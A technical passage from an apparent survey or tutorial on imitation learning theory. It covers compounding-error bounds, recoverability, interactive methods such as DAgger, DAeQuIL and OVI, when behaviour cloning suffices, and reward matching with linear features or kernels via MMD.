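On CLIFF, at least, the upper bound is not too pessimistic. The state s_x has only one action, so a fall counts once under U3, as it does under U2. Let F again contain only the rescaled true value function and its negative. H is T on CLIFF, so U3 ranges from −1/2 to 1/2 and a solver with accuracy ε leaves an error of ε/2. A learner that falls with probability p has a payoff of p/(2T), so it can fall with probability εT and lose εT², which equals εHT.

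Results on learning with limited data also support the factor H. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues show in *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning* that with an interactive expert and enough episodes, the best achievable worst-case loss is proportional to HT, up to logarithmic factors.

### The same ε allows different mistakes

On CLIFF, the rates 2εT for reward matching and 2εT² for off-policy value matching differ only because, in the off-policy game, the same ε allows a chance of falling that is T times larger. The rates therefore do not show that reward matching is T times better.

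A fairer comparison takes one policy and computes both payoffs. If F contains every function between −1/2 and 1/2, and the state includes the step number, then for any policy

½ · sup_f U2 ≤ sup_f U1 ≤ T · sup_f U2

The right-hand inequality holds because the learner and the expert can be run side by side with shared randomness, so that they take the same action as often as possible. At each step, the chance that they take different actions for the first time is at most the learner's action error at the expert's states. The chance that they have differed by any given step is therefore at most the sum of these errors, which is at most T · sup_f U2. The left-hand inequality holds because replacing the learner's states with the expert's, while keeping the learner's policy, changes the state-action frequencies by at most sup_f U1 on average.

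A policy that does well in the reward game therefore also does well in the off-policy game, up to a factor of 2. The reverse can fail by a factor of T, as it does on CLIFF. Reaching a payoff of ε is harder in the reward game, and the stronger guarantee reflects this. The three rates are directly comparable only if the same data and computation achieve the same ε in every game, which the theory does not imply.

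The rates are more useful for judging how much performance a learner could lose at a given training error. If a learner's simulated trajectories differ from the expert's by at most 0.001 on every function in F, its performance over 100 steps can fall at most 0.2 below the expert's. A cloned policy with an action error of 0.001 on recorded states might fall 10 below over the same 100 steps.

Ross and colleagues cite an example from sequence prediction where the errors are spread over the whole episode. A model predicts each item from the one before, and errs with probability ε when the previous item is correct. At test time it receives its own last prediction instead, so an error persists until another error cancels it. The expected number of wrong items is

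T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^{T+1})/(4ε) + 1/2

For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, this comes to about 4.7 wrong items, compared with 0.1 if errors did not carry over.

### Recoverability

Swamy and colleagues call an expert and a class of its action values H-recoverable if, for every state s, every action a and every f in F_QE,

| f(s, a) − E_{a′∼π_E(s)}[ f(s, a′) ] | ≤ H

Here f has not been rescaled. Each f gives the expert's action values under one candidate reward, so the left side is the size of an advantage. (Their definition has a strict inequality, but their first example needs "at most".)

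That example is LOOP, which has three states. From the start state s_0, one action leads to s_1 and the other to s_2. In s_1, the agent can stay or move to s_2, and in s_2 it can stay or move to s_1. The goal is to spend time in s_1, so let each step there earn a reward of 1 and every other step 0. The expert always heads for s_1. If the agent takes one wrong action in s_1 and the expert then takes over, the agent spends the next step in s_2 before the expert brings it back, for a total loss of 1. A wrong action in s_0 or s_2 also leads to a loss of 1, so LOOP is 1-recoverable.

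On CLIFF, a wrong action at the first step incurs a cost of 1 at each of the T steps. Even the expert cannot recover from it, so CLIFF is not H-recoverable for any H below T. The on-policy bound is therefore of order εT on LOOP, like the reward bound, and of order εT² on CLIFF, like the off-policy bound.

A small H helps only a learner that has learned how to recover. The demonstrations for LOOP never include s_2. Suppose a cloned policy goes to s_2 with probability 0.1 at the first step of a 100-step episode and then stays there. Its average action error on the expert's states is 0.001, but it loses 99 steps in about a tenth of episodes, or 9.9 steps per episode on average. If an interactive expert has taught it to leave s_2, it loses only 0.1 steps per episode on average from the same initial mistake.

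*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) examines how the loss depends on the number of steps the expert needs to recover from a mistake. The learners it considers cannot represent the expert exactly, so they keep some action error ε. If the expert can recover in one step, cloning can still lose on the order of T²ε, while FAIL, which matches the distribution of next states, loses on the order of Tε. If recovery takes k > 1 steps, FAIL can also lose on the order of T²ε, but DAgger keeps the loss on the order of kTε. If recovery is impossible, every method can lose on the order of T²ε.

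In larger problems, H is rarely this easy to compute. Swamy and colleagues bound it for problems where taking any one action and then following the expert for k − 1 steps leads to the same distribution of states as following the expert for all k steps. Expected rewards can then differ only during those k steps, so H ≤ k if rewards span a range of 1, or H ≤ 2k if they run from −1 to 1. Ross and colleagues consider experts under whom the effect of the starting state fades exponentially at rate d. Their constant u is then of order 1/(1 − e^{−d}), or roughly 10 for d = 0.1, regardless of episode length.

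H depends on the moment class as well as on the expert. For LOOP, the value of 1 holds when the only candidate rewards are the true one and its negative. If the class contains every reward between −1 and 1, some candidate gives 1 to the expert's action in s_1 and −1 to the wrong action and to everything in s_2. A wrong action in s_1 then reduces the total reward by 2 immediately and by 2 more on the next step, so H is 4.

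The effect can be much larger. Take an expert driver who stays in whichever of two empty lanes the car is in. If no candidate reward depends on the lane, an accidental lane change loses no reward. With the same expert and road, if the class includes a reward of 1 for the left lane and −1 for the right, a change to the right at the first step loses 2 units of reward on each remaining step, so H is at least 2(T − 1).

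A designer who adds candidate rewards to be safe may therefore weaken the on-policy guarantee. The constant u in Ross and colleagues' bound avoids this because it covers only the true cost and the states the learner reaches, so it can be much smaller than H. But nobody can calculate u without knowing the true cost.

### When one slip is permanent

In some tasks, a small action error causes a large loss however the learner is trained. Swamy and colleagues prove this with a two-state process called UNICYCLE. In s_1, action a_1 keeps the agent in place, and a_2 sends it to s_2, where the only action keeps it there. Every step in s_2 adds 1 to the loss. The expert always takes a_1 and has zero loss.

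Suppose the learner takes a_2 with probability κ whenever it is in s_1. If it slips at step t, it pays 1 on each of the remaining T − t steps. Hence

J(π_E) − J(π) = Σ_t κ(1 − κ)^{t−1}(T − t) = T − (1 − (1 − κ)^T)/κ

With κ = 0.01 and T = 100, the learner loses about 36.6 steps out of 100. (Swamy and colleagues add up the probability differences over both actions, so their measure of this action error would be 0.02.)

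While κT is small, the loss is about κT²/2. For κ = 0.001, the loss is 4.8 at T = 100 and 18.6 at T = 200, so doubling the horizon nearly quadruples it. This quadratic growth cannot continue indefinitely, because the learner loses at most 1 per step and therefore at most T in total. The quadratic rate therefore applies to episodes in which a slip is fairly unlikely, with κT no larger than about 1.

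The formula depends only on κ and T, so for a given κ it makes no difference whether the learner cloned demonstrations, practised in a simulator or questioned the expert. An interactive expert cannot help in s_2 because the learner has no choice to make there. The learner can only improve by making mistakes less often in s_1.

This is consistent with the linear bound for reward moments because κ measures action error, while ε measures reward-moment error. At the true reward, the payoff U1 is the imitation gap divided by 2T, or 36.6/200 = 0.183. If F contains only the rescaled reward and its negative, this is also the worst-case payoff. The linear bound is then 2 × 100 × 0.183 = 36.6, which is exactly the loss. An action error of 0.01 produces a reward-moment error of 0.183 because U1 counts every step the learner spends in s_2. For small κT, the reward-moment error is about κT/4, and multiplying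 it by 2T gives the quadratic loss.

A solver that reduces the reward-moment error to 0.01 guarantees a loss of at most 2, but reaching that error requires reducing κ to about 0.0004, or one slip in roughly 2,400 steps. Swamy and colleagues conclude that in tasks like this, the action error has to shrink in proportion to 1/T to keep the loss linear in T, which can be hard in practice. Reward matching does at least penalize the slip heavily during training, since the payoff rises with every step spent in s_2, whereas a cloning loss treats the slip like any other wrong action.

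### What the bounds assume

The payoffs use the expert's exact moments, but in practice the learner estimates them from N trajectories. If the estimated payoff is within η of the true payoff for every policy and every f, an ε-approximate equilibrium of the estimated game has a true worst-case payoff of at most ε + 2η. The bound then becomes 2(ε + 2η)T for reward moments and 2(ε + 2η)T² for off-policy Q moments.

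The lower bounds show how much performance a learner can lose from a given estimation error, but they do not determine how large that error will be. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, point out that N, the number of demonstrations, does not appear in the classical reduction from cloning error to lost performance. In the standard example of quadratic loss, a learner needs only one trajectory to match the expert's performance. The same is true of CLIFF, where one demonstration shows the right action in every state the expert visits. A sensible learner might never make the errors these examples assume.

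The function class must also contain the true reward or value function. In all three games, approximating that function with an error of at most e before rescaling adds at most 2eT to the bound, as it did with Abbeel and Ng's features. For rewards, an error of 0.01 adds 2 over 100 steps. Action values can be as large as 100 over the same horizon, so a 1% error at that scale gives e = 1 and adds 200. No learner could lose more than that, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

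The assumption that the solver reaches an approximate equilibrium is hard to check with neural networks. A low payoff during training may mean that the learner matches the expert, or that the discriminator failed to find a function on which they differ. In the second case, the low payoff doesn't guarantee a small imitation gap, because the bound on the gap depends on the worst-case payoff.

The bounds also assume that Π contains the expert's policy. Swamy's thesis focuses on the case where it does not. Compounding errors are in general unavoidable in that case, though later work found them milder when Π does contain the expert's policy. For the reward game, Swamy uses a separate recoverability constant for each state to bound how much the best policy in Π can lose.

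Let K^E(s) be the largest advantage, over all actions and candidate rewards, when the expert acts after the first action in s. For any π in Π, the smallest worst-case gap achievable in Π is at most

E_π[ Σ_t K^E(s_t) ‖π_E(·|s_t) − π(·|s_t)‖₁ ]

The last factor is the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities. The bound is small if some policy in Π rarely disagrees with the expert, and disagrees only where the expert could recover with little loss of reward.

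Swamy notes that this can be far too pessimistic, because an expert may perform well along its own path and badly elsewhere. In the toy car example, with the same rewards but T = 100, suppose the expert always holds the lane but would freeze on the verge, and every policy in Π drifts with probability at least 0.01. A learner that drifts with probability 0.01 and always steers back loses 1 on each drift and 0.5 on each return, or about 1.5 per episode. With the true reward and its negative as the only candidates, the bound is almost 200, although the expert earns only 100. The bound includes one loss because the expert cannot leave the verge, and another because the learner steers back when the expert would not.

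To fix this, Swamy compares the learner with a third policy, π*, which need not belong to Π. The bound then has two parts: the worst-case gap between the expert and π*, and the expression above with π* in place of the expert. For the car, let π* hold the lane and steer back from the verge. It never leaves the lane, so it performs exactly as well as the expert. A drift lowers its performance by at most 1.5, and on the verge it acts as the learner does. The bound falls to about 3, while the actual loss is 1.5.

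Choosing π* = π_E gives back the earlier bound, so the best choice of π* gives a bound at least as tight. Choosing π* = π makes the bound exact but uninformative, because it only restates the gap between the expert and the learner. A useful π* performs about as well as the expert and can recover from the learner's mistakes with little loss of performance. The bound only requires that such a policy exists, so the learner does not need to know it or see it in action.

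## When a simulator or a queryable expert is worth having

The 2021 bounds suggest that a learner with only demonstrations risks a loss that grows with the square of the horizon, and that interaction avoids this risk. But interaction requires either an accurate simulator or an expert to label the states that a partly trained policy reaches. Later work found that cloning often does well enough without either, and that the 2021 bounds do not capture the best reasons for interaction.

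### Learning from corrections: DAgger and DAeQuIL

DAgger, the standard way to use an interactive expert, starts from a cloned policy and alternates between collecting expert labels on the states the learner visits and refitting to all the data so far. In the toy car example, if the cloned policy drifts onto the verge, the expert labels that state "steer back", and the training data for the next policy then includes an example of how to recover.

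DAeQuIL, the moment-matching version by Swamy and colleagues, collects data the same way but fits the policy differently. After run i, the discriminator picks the function f_i that most penalises the learner's actions relative to the expert's at the states of that run. The learner stores f_i with those states. The next policy π minimises the average of f_i(s, π(s)) over the states of run i, summed over all past runs, plus a cloning loss and a regularisation term.

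To see why this works, let l_i(π) be the average of f_i(s, π(s)) − f_i(s, π_E(s)) over the states of run i. Refitting to all past losses is a no-regret strategy under suitable convexity conditions. After enough runs, the learner's average loss exceeds that of the best single policy in Π by at most δ. If Π contains the expert's policy, the best single policy has a loss of at most zero, so

(1/M) Σ_i l_i(π_i) ≤ δ

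where M is the number of runs. Because f_i was the worst case for π_i, each l_i(π_i) is the worst-case payoff of that run's policy. At least one of the M policies therefore has a worst-case payoff of at most δ.

Swamy and colleagues compared the two methods on a simulated drone flying through a forest. The expert only cares about getting through, so it dodges trees on either side. A policy trained with squared error learns the expert's average action. If the expert turns 30 degrees left half the time and 30 degrees right the other half, the average is straight ahead, into the tree. Corrections do not help because the new labels have the same average, so DAgger's drone hits the first tree it meets.

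For DAeQuIL, the operator supplied two moments, an indicator of an imminent crash and the absolute difference between the current and proposed headings. When the indicator is on, the expert makes a large heading change, which a policy can match by turning sharply to either side but not by flying straight. Over 10 trials on a single forest layout, DAeQuIL's policies got much further than DAgger's.

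The experiment shows how much well-chosen moments can help, but the comparison is not entirely fair to DAgger. The operator gave DAeQuIL moments that captured what mattered, and gave DAgger a loss that averages two good actions into a bad one. A version of DAgger that predicted probabilities for "left", "straight" and "right" would avoid this averaging.

The two methods tied on LunarLander, a rocket-landing task. The experimenters hid the position of the lander's legs from the policy to make the task harder, but cloning alone still nearly matched the expert. With 25 demonstrations, cloning also came close to the expert on two simulated walking robots, scoring 2,083 to the expert's 2,154 on HalfCheetah and 2,526 to the expert's 2,585 on Ant.

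### Why cloning can avoid the quadratic loss

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, gave a theoretical explanation for results like these. They assume realizability, meaning that Π contains the expert's policy, and for simplicity take Π to be finite. They also assume that the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and R. R can be as large as T if the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, but it is 1 for episodes of any length if the only reward is 1 for success.

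In the older analysis, cloning a deterministic expert from N demonstrations gives an average error per step of order log|Π|/N. The loss in total reward can be RT times that error, or RT log|Π|/N, which is quadratic in T when R = T.

Foster and colleagues measure error per episode instead of per step. Let p be the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert at least once in an episode. Without a disagreement the two earn the same reward, and with one the learner loses at most R, so the imitation gap is at most Rp. The value of p is the same whether the expert or the learner is acting, because their trajectories are identical until they first disagree. The shift from the expert's states to the learner's, which usually worsens such bounds, therefore adds nothing to this one.

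It remains to bound p, which is easy when every candidate policy is deterministic. Log loss is then infinite for any candidate that contradicts a recorded action. A candidate that disagrees with the expert in a fraction p of episodes has finite loss on N demonstrations with probability (1 − p)^N ≤ e^{−pN}. By a union bound over the policy class Π, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate with finite loss has p ≤ log(|Π|/δ)/N.

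The full theorem also covers candidates that randomise. Minimising log loss then amounts to maximum likelihood estimation of the distribution of whole trajectories. With probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ)/N

For 1,000 candidate policies, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 demonstrations, the right-hand side is about 0.0085R, so the learner loses less than 1% of the largest possible reward, whatever the horizon.

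This is consistent with the quadratic lower bound. The off-policy learner on CLIFF falls with probability εT at the first step, so p = εT and the loss is εT². That is correct for a learner with error ε, but N demonstrations usually rule out such a learner. They limit p to about log|Π|/N, and since this learner makes at most one mistake per episode, its average error per step is only p/T. An average error as large as log|Π|/N requires mistakes that cluster, such as being wrong at every step of a rare kind of episode, and compounding adds little to the loss of a learner like that. The older analysis multiplies the worst case for learning by the worst case for compounding, although the two cannot occur in the same learner.

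The argument depends on log|Π| staying fixed as T grows, which is reasonable if one network chooses the actions at every step. If the policy has separate parameters for each step, log|Π| grows in proportion to T and the quadratic rate returns. Interaction helps in that case. For a version of DAgger with log loss, Foster and colleagues prove a bound of order H log|Π|/N, up to logarithmic factors, with H computed for the true reward. For a shared network, their DAgger bound is of order HT log|Π|/N, which improves on cloning's T log|Π|/N only if H is well below 1.

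No interactive method can change this in general. Foster and colleagues construct problems with two states, two actions, two candidate policies and H = 1 in which every algorithm loses at least a constant times T/N. For example, suppose one episode in N starts on an unfamiliar road and stays there. For large N, there is a 37% chance that N episodes all miss that road, whether they are demonstrations or the learner's own drives with the expert watching. If the learner then guesses wrongly about the road, it loses reward on all T steps of any episode there.

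Experiments on Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, and the Atari game BeamRider are consistent with the theory. As the horizon grew, the cloned policy's loss as a share of total reward stayed the same on Walker2d and fell slightly on BeamRider. Experts who randomise are harder to imitate. With R = T, the number of demonstrations needed for a fixed gap can again grow as T², but the same lower bound applies to interactive learners.

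With a shared network, interaction is usually worthwhile only when some other assumption fails. Viano and colleagues list two such cases. Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) found that errors compound again when the policy class Π does not contain the expert's policy. Sriraman and colleagues (2026) found that when some recorded actions in the demonstrations come from a different policy, offline methods that fit a policy can need exponentially many demonstrations, while their interactive method does not.

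### Experts who see more than the learner

A common reason Π lacks the expert's policy is that the expert reacts to something the learner cannot see. A human driver, for example, understands the scene better than the car's perception system does. The usual remedy is to give the learner a history of past observations and actions, from which it might infer what is missing. Practitioners often find that the car then repeats its last action, for instance braking because it was already braking. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* calls this the latching effect and explains it with a small gambling problem.

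There are five levers, and one of them is correct for the whole episode. The expert knows which. The learner does not, but after each pull it sees a noisy signal of whether the lever was correct. Let c be the correct lever and h the history so far. A learner that reasons as cloning does computes

p(c | h) ∝ p(c) Π_i π_E(a_i | c, s_i) P(s_{i+1} | s_i, a_i, c)

where Π_i denotes a product over past steps and P gives the probability of what the learner sees next. An on-policy learner leaves out the factor π_E(a_i | c, s_i). That factor belongs in the formula when the expert chose the past actions, because the expert's choices reveal the correct lever. When the learner chose them, they reveal nothing.

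Suppose the expert pulls the correct lever 90% of the time and the signal is wrong 20% of the time. The learner's first pull is random, and it picks a wrong lever, which the signal correctly reports. This feedback makes that lever four times less likely to be the correct one, relative to any other. But the expert would pull the correct lever with probability 0.9 and any particular wrong one with probability 0.025, a ratio of 36. A cloned policy that treats its own pull as the expert's therefore makes the wrong lever nine times more likely, relative to any other. It then pulls that lever again, which further raises the probability it assigns to it.

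In simulations with 2,000 pulls per episode, the on-policy learner matched the expert at every noise level where the signal carried any information. The off-policy learner matched the expert in some settings, but a slight change in the noise could make it pull its first lever forever, which is correct in one episode out of five. The formula accounts for these sudden changes. With the expert above, the odds of a wrong lever shrink on average only while the signal's error rate is below about 3%. If the expert errs half the time, its pulls are weaker evidence and the threshold rises to 20%.

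*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* extends the result to moment matching in the limit of long episodes. It assumes that the history eventually reveals the context and that the learner can eventually use it to match the expert. For reward moments, the long-run average gap per step is at most the matching error that remains late in the episode. For on-policy Q moments, it is at most that error times H. The off-policy bound adds up the errors from every step, and in some problems early mistakes do continue to hurt the learner's performance. Reward matching only needs an environment to practise in, so the learner can escape the latching effect without an interactive expert.

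The paper also tested cloning and DAgger on HalfCheetah with a hidden target speed, where the learner saw only whether it was running too fast or too slowly. Cloning performed worse when given the last five steps of history. DAgger did not, and it eventually predicted the expert's actions better with history than without. Results were similar on Ant, where the learner found out the target speed after 200 steps. Each method was run only four times. These experiments also did not include reward matching, so the evidence here for using a simulator without a queryable expert is mostly theoretical.

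### When actions are continuous

The log-loss argument requires the learner to agree exactly with the expert throughout most episodes, which almost never happens with steering angles or motor torques. A learner whose steering is always off by a thousandth of a degree disagrees at every step, so p = 1 and the bound is useless.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, showed that errors can then compound exponentially, even when the expert and the dynamics are smooth and deterministic and the system is stable. Stable here means that the effect of a disturbance dies away exponentially fast. The result applies to a learner that does not know the dynamics and outputs a smooth deterministic policy, possibly with noise that is the same in every state. In some of these problems, the learner's error when it acts is at least e^{cT}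 times the best achievable error on the expert's states, for some constant c > 0. This holds for every method that learns such a policy from demonstrations alone, including inverse reinforcement learning without further interaction.

The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert stabilises its own system but would destabilise the other, and the learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which system it faces. Doing nothing would be stable in both systems but would not imitate the expert, and any attempt to imitate the expert destabilises one of them. If an initial error of 0.001 then grows by 10% per step, it reaches about 14 after 100 steps.

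This is consistent with the 2εT² bound for off-policy Q moments, because ε in that bound is the worst-case difference in action values, whereas the error here is a distance between actions. If the learner's policy amplifies small deviations, its action values change steeply with the action, so a tiny error in the action can produce a large error in the moments.

Some remedies require no interaction. Simchowitz and colleagues tested several policies on a deliberately difficult stable system. Cloning with squared error did badly, and a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, did better. Committing to blocks of four or eight actions improved the diffusion policy further, because the policy cannot react to its own errors during a block, which gives the stable system time to damp them. However, sending no control signal, or random ones,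 eventually beat every learned policy. The experiment is therefore better evidence that simple cloning can fail than that blocks of actions work well in general.

Ordinary cloning works with limited compounding of errors if the expert stabilises the system and the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. Without such data, errors can compound exponentially for any offline method when the system is unstable. All the negative results depend on the dynamics being unknown. When the dynamics are known, some procedures avoid the problem, though they may be slow to compute, so a good simulator can be more useful here than in discrete problems.

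### When the learner is smaller than the expert

A learner may also be unable to represent the expert's policy because its network is too small. Viano and colleagues showed that an interactive expert helps in this case if the learner can still represent the expert's action values. Their algorithm, OVI, solves the on-policy Q game one step of the episode at a time, as described earlier.

Let s_1, …, s_n be the states it collects for one step of the episode, and a_i^E the expert's action in s_i. Starting from uniformly random actions, OVI repeats two updates K times:

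- f_k is the candidate value function that maximises Σ_i ( f(s_i, a_i^E) − E_{a∼π_k(s_i)}[ f(s_i, a) ] )
- π_{k+1}(a | s) is proportional to π_k(a | s) · exp( η f_k(s, a) )

Here η is a step size, and a high f means a good action. The policy for this step of the episode is the average of π_1 through π_K.

In every state, the exponential update guarantees that the learner's actions, averaged over the K updates, score below the expert's by at most order Q_max √(log|A|/K), where Q_max is the largest possible total reward and |A| is the number of actions. Since each f_k is the worst case for π_k on the collected states, this also limits the worst-case shortfall of the average policy, up to sampling error. Keeping the shortfall at each step below ε/T requires K of order T² Q_max² log|A| / ε². The guarantee holds whatever the expert does, so no policy class has to contain the expert's policy.

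With high probability, OVI reaches a gap of at most ε after a number of expert queries of order

T⁵ Q_max⁴ log|A| log(|F|/δ) / ε⁴

up to logarithmic factors, where F is the set of candidate value functions and δ is the probability of failure. The high powers arise because the sampled states must give accurate estimates for every policy OVI might produce. Such a policy combines up to K value functions, so the logarithm of the number of possible policies is about K log|F|. Estimating payoffs of size Q_max to within ε/T multiplies this by T² Q_max² / ε², and there are T steps to learn.

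Halving ε multiplies the bound by 16. Doubling T multiplies it by 32 if Q_max stays fixed, and by 512 if Q_max doubles too. The bound is far too pessimistic to use for planning. A variant called OVI+ reuses expert labels across updates and collects fresh learner trajectories instead. It reduces the number of expert queries to order T³ Q_max² log|F| / ε², which is useful when the expert's time costs more than the simulator's.

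Action values can be much simpler than a policy when the expert makes arbitrary choices. In one of Viano and colleagues' examples, the learner sees a string of n bits and has three actions, two equally good and one bad. The expert picks between the good actions by applying a complicated rule to the string. The value function only has to separate the good actions from the bad one, and a two-parameter class contains it for every possible rule. A policy class that covers every rule needs at least 2^(2^n − n − 1) members, which is 2^1,013 for n = 10.

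Demonstrations alone cannot exploit this simplicity. Viano and colleagues construct a family of two-step problems with about X states and only two candidate value functions. To guarantee a gap of ε on the whole family, every offline algorithm needs on the order of X/ε demonstrations, while OVI needs only one query in a state the expert never visits. The earlier three-state example, with a loss of at least 1/4, shows that even unlimited data may not be enough for offline learners that derive their policy from value functions. In 500 simulated runs on such problems, OVI's loss fell to zero, while SPOIL, an offline value-based method, kept losing a constant amount. Offline value matching can work if an optimal expert's demonstrations cover all the relevant states, but Viano and colleagues do not expect this to be easy to satisfy in practice.

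| What the learner can represent | Demonstrations only | Interactive expert |
|---|---|---|
| The reward | Not enough in general | Not enough in general |
| The expert's action values | Not enough in general | Enough (OVI) |
| The expert's policy | Enough (cloning) | Enough (DAgger) |

Viano and colleagues tested this on four small control tasks (CartPole, Acrobot, LunarLander and Pendulum), using trained experts with two hidden layers of 64 units. The learners had the same depth but widths from 2 to 64. Offline methods received 10 expert trajectories, interactive methods received 10 rounds of labels, and each experiment ran with 50 random seeds. Cloning and DAgger did well at width 64 but deteriorated as the networks shrank. OVI had the best average performance at every width and still did well at width 2. SPOIL generally deteriorated faster than OVI.

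The ranking of methods varied by task, which the averages don't show. Both value-based methods clearly beat cloning and DAgger on CartPole and Acrobot, whereas the two interactive methods did best on LunarLander and Pendulum, so the choice of moments mattered more in the first pair of tasks and interaction mattered more in the second. The experiments used an approximation of OVI, with one network for all steps and gradient updates, so the theorem does not cover them. The results are encouraging for small learners, but the tasks are simple.

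A separate test compared OVI and DAgger on a synthetic problem with many equally good policies. OVI's performance approached the expert's much faster than DAgger's did, but its trajectories never became more like the expert's. DAgger used its queries to learn which of several equally good actions the expert preferred.

### Deciding what to pay for

Cloning with log loss is a good default if the actions are discrete, the learner sees what the expert reacts to, one network that can represent the expert's policy serves every step, and the recorded actions really are the expert's. Under these conditions extra money is usually better spent on demonstrations than on interaction. Otherwise, the choice depends on which condition fails:

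- **The expert sees more than the learner.** Practise in a simulator with reward matching, or query the expert, provided that the history eventually reveals the missing information and early mistakes are recoverable. If the history never reveals it, interaction cannot supply it.
- **The actions are continuous.** If the system is stable, first try more varied demonstrations, blocks of actions or a diffusion policy. If it is unstable and the demonstrations stay close to one path, get a simulator or an interactive expert.
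- **The learner is too small to copy the expert.** Pay for expert queries. Match action values if many actions are equally good and the learner can represent those values. DAgger is simpler and may be enough if the learner can nearly represent the policy.
- **A single mistake is irreversible.** Neither kind of access removes the cost of the mistake. Spend the budget on making it rarer, and do not let a half-trained policy practise on the real system.

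Low error on held-out demonstrations does not show that cloning has worked, since a policy that learns to repeat its last action or destabilises a continuous system can also have low error. Where it is safe, a few trial runs of the cloned policy are an easy check before setting up a simulator or a queryable expert.

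## Choosing fixed features or a kernel

A learner that matches reward moments needs a class F of candidate rewards. F determines which distance from the expert the learner minimises, and so which mistakes count as small. The learner can compute this distance directly, without training a discriminator, when F consists of either rewards that are linear in a fixed list of features or rewards from the function space of a kernel.

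### Linear rewards and dual norms

Let d = μ(π) − μ(π_E) be the difference between the learner's and the expert's feature totals. Under a reward w · φ, their performance differs by w · d, and the discriminator picks the weights w that make this as large as possible. The result depends on how the class limits the weights:

- If the Euclidean length of w is at most 1 (an ℓ2 ball), the distance is ‖d‖₂, as in Abbeel and Ng's argument. The discriminator attains it by pointing w in the direction of d.
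- If the absolute weights sum to at most 1 (an ℓ1 ball), w · d is at most the largest |d_i|. The discriminator attains this by putting all the weight on that one feature.
- If each weight lies between −1 and 1 (an ℓ∞ ball), the discriminator gives every feature a weight of 1 or −1 to match the sign of d_i, and the distance is Σ |d_i|.

Mathematicians call each of these distances the dual norm of the norm that limits w.

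Suppose the learner's feature totals are (3, 1) and the expert's are (2, 2), so d = (1, −1). The three distances are √2, 1 and 2. The weights that attain them are (0.71, −0.71), (1, 0) and (1, −1).

All three distances are zero when the totals agree, so the choice matters only for an imperfect match. With 100 features that are each off by 0.01, the largest difference is 0.01, the Euclidean distance is 0.1 and the sum of the differences is 1. Abbeel and Ng assumed that the absolute weights sum to at most 1, so bounding the largest difference would have been enough. They used the Euclidean distance, which is never smaller, so their guarantee holds but requires a closer match than necessary.

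Syed and Schapire (2007) require the feature weights to be nonnegative and sum to 1, which suits a designer who knows whether each feature is good or bad. Under this constraint, the learner is not penalized for beating the expert on a feature.

The units of the features also matter. Recording following distance in centimetres instead of metres multiplies that entry of d by 100, so the learner will mostly try to match following distance.

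### From a list of features to a kernel

Suppose the expert drives 1 metre from the kerb half the time and 2 metres from it the other half. The learner drives 0 metres from the kerb half the time and 3 metres from it the other half. Both average 1.5 metres, so any reward that is linear in the distance gives them the same total. Adding squared distance as a feature would distinguish them, because it averages 2.5 for the expert and 4.5 for the learner. But a robot with dozens of state variables has too many powers and products of those variables for a designer to list.

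A kernel k(x, y) replaces the list with a measure of similarity between two state-action pairs x and y. It equals the inner product of two feature vectors, φ(x) · φ(y), which may be infinitely long. A polynomial kernel of degree 2 corresponds to all powers and products up to degree 2. The Gaussian kernel

k(x, y) = exp( −‖x − y‖² / σ )

corresponds to infinitely many features. The number σ is its bandwidth.

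Let P be the learner's normalised occupancy and Q the expert's. The mean embedding of P is the average feature vector m_P = E_P[φ(x)], which is the kernel version of feature expectations. Every function f in the kernel's function space is linear in the features, so E_P[f] is the inner product of f with m_P. Taking the largest difference over the unit ball is then the Cauchy–Schwarz argument again, and it gives the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

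MMD(P, Q) = ‖m_P − m_Q‖

Expanding the square leaves only inner products of features, which the kernel supplies:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are independent draws from P, and y and y′ are independent draws from Q. The witness function also has a closed form:

f*(z) = ( E[k(x, z)] − E[k(y, z)] ) / MMD

It is high where the learner goes more often than the expert and low where the expert goes more often, so it can serve directly as a cost for the learner.

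With σ = 1 in the example of the two drivers, points 1 metre apart have similarity e^(−1) = 0.368, points 2 metres apart have similarity 0.018, and points 3 metres apart have similarity almost 0.

- The learner's points are 0 and 3. Averaging over all four ordered pairs, including each point with itself, gives (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.500.
- The expert's points are 1 and 2, which gives (1 + 1 + 0.368 + 0.368)/4 = 0.684.
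- Between learner and expert, the average is (0.368 + 0.018 + 0.018 + 0.368)/4 = 0.193.

So MMD² = 0.500 + 0.684 − 0.386 = 0.798, and the MMD is 0.89. Before dividing by the MMD, the witness is 0.31 at the learner's two positions and −0.49 at the expert's. A learner that minimises the witness as its cost moves away from the kerb and in from 3 metres.

### What the bandwidth does

With σ = 0.01, even points half a metre apart have a similarity of almost zero. The MMD between the two drivers is 1, and it stays at 1 if the learner improves to 0.5 and 2.5 metres. The witness is close to zero everywhere except right next to the data, so it gives the learner no direction to move in. With σ = 100, all the points have a similarity of almost one, and the MMD is only 0.03. A very wide Gaussian kernel mostly compares averages, which are the same for these two drivers.

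Comparing the MMD between two halves of the expert's demonstrations with the MMD between the expert and an untrained policy helps to diagnose a bad bandwidth. If the bandwidth is too narrow, the two values are similar, because N learner points and M expert points that all look different have an MMD² of 1/N + 1/M whatever the learner does. If the bandwidth is too wide, the MMD drops to the expert-against-expert level during training while the behaviour is still visibly wrong. A variable with a large numerical range can cause either problem by dominating ‖x − y‖, so it helps to rescale the variables first.

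*Imitation Learning via Kernel Mean Embedding* (Kim and Park, 2018) uses the sum of two Gaussian kernels, with bandwidths set from the data. The first kernel's σ is the median squared distance between points pooled from the expert and the initial policy, which suits the start of training, when the two are far apart. The second kernel's σ is the median squared distance among the expert's points alone, which suits the end of training.

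### Imitation with a fixed kernel

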